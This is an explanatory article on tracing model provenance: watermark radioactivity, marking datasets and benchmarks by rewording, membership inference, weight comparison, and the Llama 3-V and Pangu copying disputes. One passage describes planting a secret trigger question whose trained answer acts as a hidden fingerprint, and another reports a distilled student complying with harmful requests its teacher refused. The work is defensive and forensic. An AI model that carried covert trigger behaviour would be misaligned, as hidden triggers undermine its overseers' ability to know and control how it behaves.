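Gu and colleagues trained a student on watermarked answers from a version of Llama 2 that refused every harmful request in their test. The student complied with 71% of those requests, and its harmful answers had a median p-value of 0.002 under the teacher's key, so a detector would probably have attributed them to the teacher. The researchers concluded that people shouldn't use watermarks to attribute text to a specific model. The same caution applies to inferring what a model was trained on, because a model that a third developer trains on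 the student's answers may carry the teacher's mark even though that developer never used the teacher.

### Marking a dataset before publishing it

The owner of a dataset can use radioactivity even if no model wrote the data. The owner has a language model reword each document with a keyed watermark, publishes only the reworded version, and later uses the key to test suspect models. The trace doesn't depend on a licence tag, so relabelling the dataset wouldn't remove it. If Stanford had marked the Alpaca data this way, models trained on the mislabelled copies might have contained the trace, at least where nobody had replaced the answers with GPT-4's.

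*How good is post-hoc watermarking with language model rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues at Meta, 2025) studied how well the rewording step works. The researchers could strongly watermark open-ended text such as books while keeping its meaning. Code was much harder because a reworded program still has to work. Gumbel-max best balanced detection and quality, so *TextSeal* builds on it.

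Watermarking by rewording suits test questions because their writers care about difficulty, not exact wording. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), Sander's team reworded benchmark questions before adding them to the training data of models with a billion parameters. When the leaked questions raised a model's score on one benchmark by 5 points, the watermark test gave a p-value of about 0.001. The method is harder to apply to other texts. A novelist is unlikely to agree to publish a machine's paraphrase, and no one can mark data that is already in circulation, such as Books3.

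The main alternative, membership inference, needs no mark. It tests whether a particular text was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts that text unusually well. Deciding what counts as unusual is difficult. A model may predict a passage well because it was trained on the passage, because other documents quote it or because the wording is ordinary. The examiner therefore needs comparable texts that certainly weren't in the training data.

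Suitable comparison texts are hard to find. Examiners often compare suspected training texts from before a model's cutoff date with texts written afterwards. The later texts mention new people and events, so a test can tell the two groups apart by those differences rather than by whether the model trained on them. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that most tests for whether a text was in the training data barely beat guessing. They traced some of the apparent successes to such differences between the groups.

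A watermark avoids this confusion because the owner chose the key at random. The date, subject and difficulty of a text affect its score under the true key no more than under any other key, so an examiner can compare the true key's score with scores under other keys. Membership inference can still be strong without a watermark when the examiner has the exact training text and the model's weights. Sander and colleagues reached a p-value of 10⁻³⁰ this way, but they found no method that worked reliably without a watermark in the other three settings in the table above.

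### Recognising a model by its weights or habits

When someone copies a model instead of training a new one on its answers, the best evidence is often in the weights, which further training usually changes only slightly. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, found that the overall direction of a model's weights hardly changed during continued training, fine-tuning or training on human feedback. A good comparison has to ignore the order of the model's internal units, because a consistent reordering changes the file but not the model's answers.

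Merging leaves a weaker form of the same evidence. Suppose two developers fine-tune the same base model and a third averages their weights. The result is the base model plus half of each developer's changes. Comparing weights still clearly identifies the base, but each developer's contribution is harder to detect.

A publisher can also plant a fingerprint by training the model to give a particular answer to a secret question. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, reported that such responses survived later fine-tuning. Cong, Ran and colleagues (2024), in *Have You Merged My Model?*, found that fingerprints of this type survived merging but the weight watermarks they tested did not. But ordinary training removed another planted behaviour, the learned text watermark that Gu's team studied.

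Neither kind of fingerprint is much use against distillation. A student built on other weights often has a different size and learns only to produce similar text, so nothing in its training moves its weights towards the teacher's. For example, DeepSeek made the teacher in the TextSeal experiment by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B on answers from DeepSeek-R1. A comparison of weights would correctly identify Qwen2.5-14B as that model's ancestor, but would not show that it learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers.

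A planted response will normally be missing from the student too, since the developer is unlikely to ask the secret question while collecting answers. The provider therefore has to put the mark into answers that the student will learn from. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) requires that students trained on the marked reasoning almost always show the mark, that students trained on clean reasoning almost never show it, and that neither teacher nor student lose much accuracy.

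| Evidence | After further training | After merging | In a student built on other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar weights | Usually remains | Partly remains | Absent |
| Planted response | Often remains | Remained in Cong and colleagues' tests | Absent unless the teacher's answers taught it |
| Unusual skills and mistakes | May fade | May fade | May appear, but can have other causes |
| Inherited watermark | Weakens, sometimes too far to detect | Not measured in these studies | Present if enough of the training text was marked |

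In 2024, unusual skills and mistakes helped settle a dispute over whether one model had been copied from another. A small team that included two Stanford students released Llama 3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Users noticed that its structure and code closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University. Llama 3-V could also read characters on bamboo slips from ancient China, and it made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. ModelBest said its team had scanned and labelled the images of the slips itself and had never published them. Two of the Llama 3-V developers apologised, and the team withdrew the model.

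The model's skill with the bamboo slips was persuasive evidence because it had no obvious innocent source. Most habits are weaker evidence. A model that calls itself Claude may have trained on Claude's answers directly, or on web pages where other people had posted them.

A 2025 dispute was not resolved as clearly. A group calling itself HonestAGI compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. It measured how widely the weights in one part of the network varied from layer to layer and reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied having built Pangu by further training another company's model.

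A correlation of 0.927 is high, but it isn't a p-value. Models with similar designs and training may show similar patterns from layer to layer, so the number means little without results from many pairs of unrelated models. Even proof that Huawei's model was derived from Qwen2.5-14B wouldn't have shown a licence violation, because Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The accusation was mainly about credit and Huawei's claim to have developed the model itself.

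### What a court or regulator could infer

The null hypothesis of a radioactivity test, as Chang and colleagues define it, is that the suspect model's answers in a given field contain no information about the provider's key. Rejecting it is good evidence that the model learned from text marked with that key, but doesn't show who collected the text, whether that person had agreed to the provider's terms, or how much the model improved.

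The developer may have acquired the text indirectly, by downloading a dataset that someone else collected, scraping web pages where customers had posted the teacher's answers, or paying workers who used a chatbot without permission. These explanations are harder to rule out when the test is more sensitive. With open weights and the exact training answers, a test can return a positive result when only 1% of the training data is marked, a level a developer might reach by accident. The newer interface test needed much more than 10%, so a positive result from it is stronger evidence of deliberate collection, but it still doesn't identify who collected the data.

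As with flagged essays, a positive result is less reliable when few of the tested models learned from the teacher. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, 10 of which learned from the teacher. At a false-positive rate of 1% and the detection rate that Chang's team measured for a window of three, the test catches six or seven of the 10 and wrongly flags about 10 others. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it catches four or five and wrongly flags about one. A positive result is more reliable when account records or other evidence had already pointed to the model's developer.

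The way the provider runs the test also needs checking, because the provider holds the key, often chooses the questions and gains from a positive result. If it tried many keys, fields or suspects and reported only the best match, the p-value would be meaningless. To guard against this, the provider could deposit a hash of the key with a third party before any dispute, fix the questions and the threshold in advance, and let an independent examiner run the test and report every attempt.

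An interface test could justify demanding better evidence. A court that can order disclosure might give an independent examiner access to the suspect model's weights, which allow a far more sensitive test, or to its training records, which could show where the text came from. A negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one, because later training can hide the mark and a test in one field reveals little about others.

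Timing limits how much these tests can help in the current disputes. Anthropic announced Claude's text watermark on 14 August 2026, but the exchanges it counted in its September report took place between March and July. Text from those exchanges wouldn't have carried the watermark, so testing for it can't show whether anyone trained on them. Such a test could help with models trained on answers Claude gave after the marking began.
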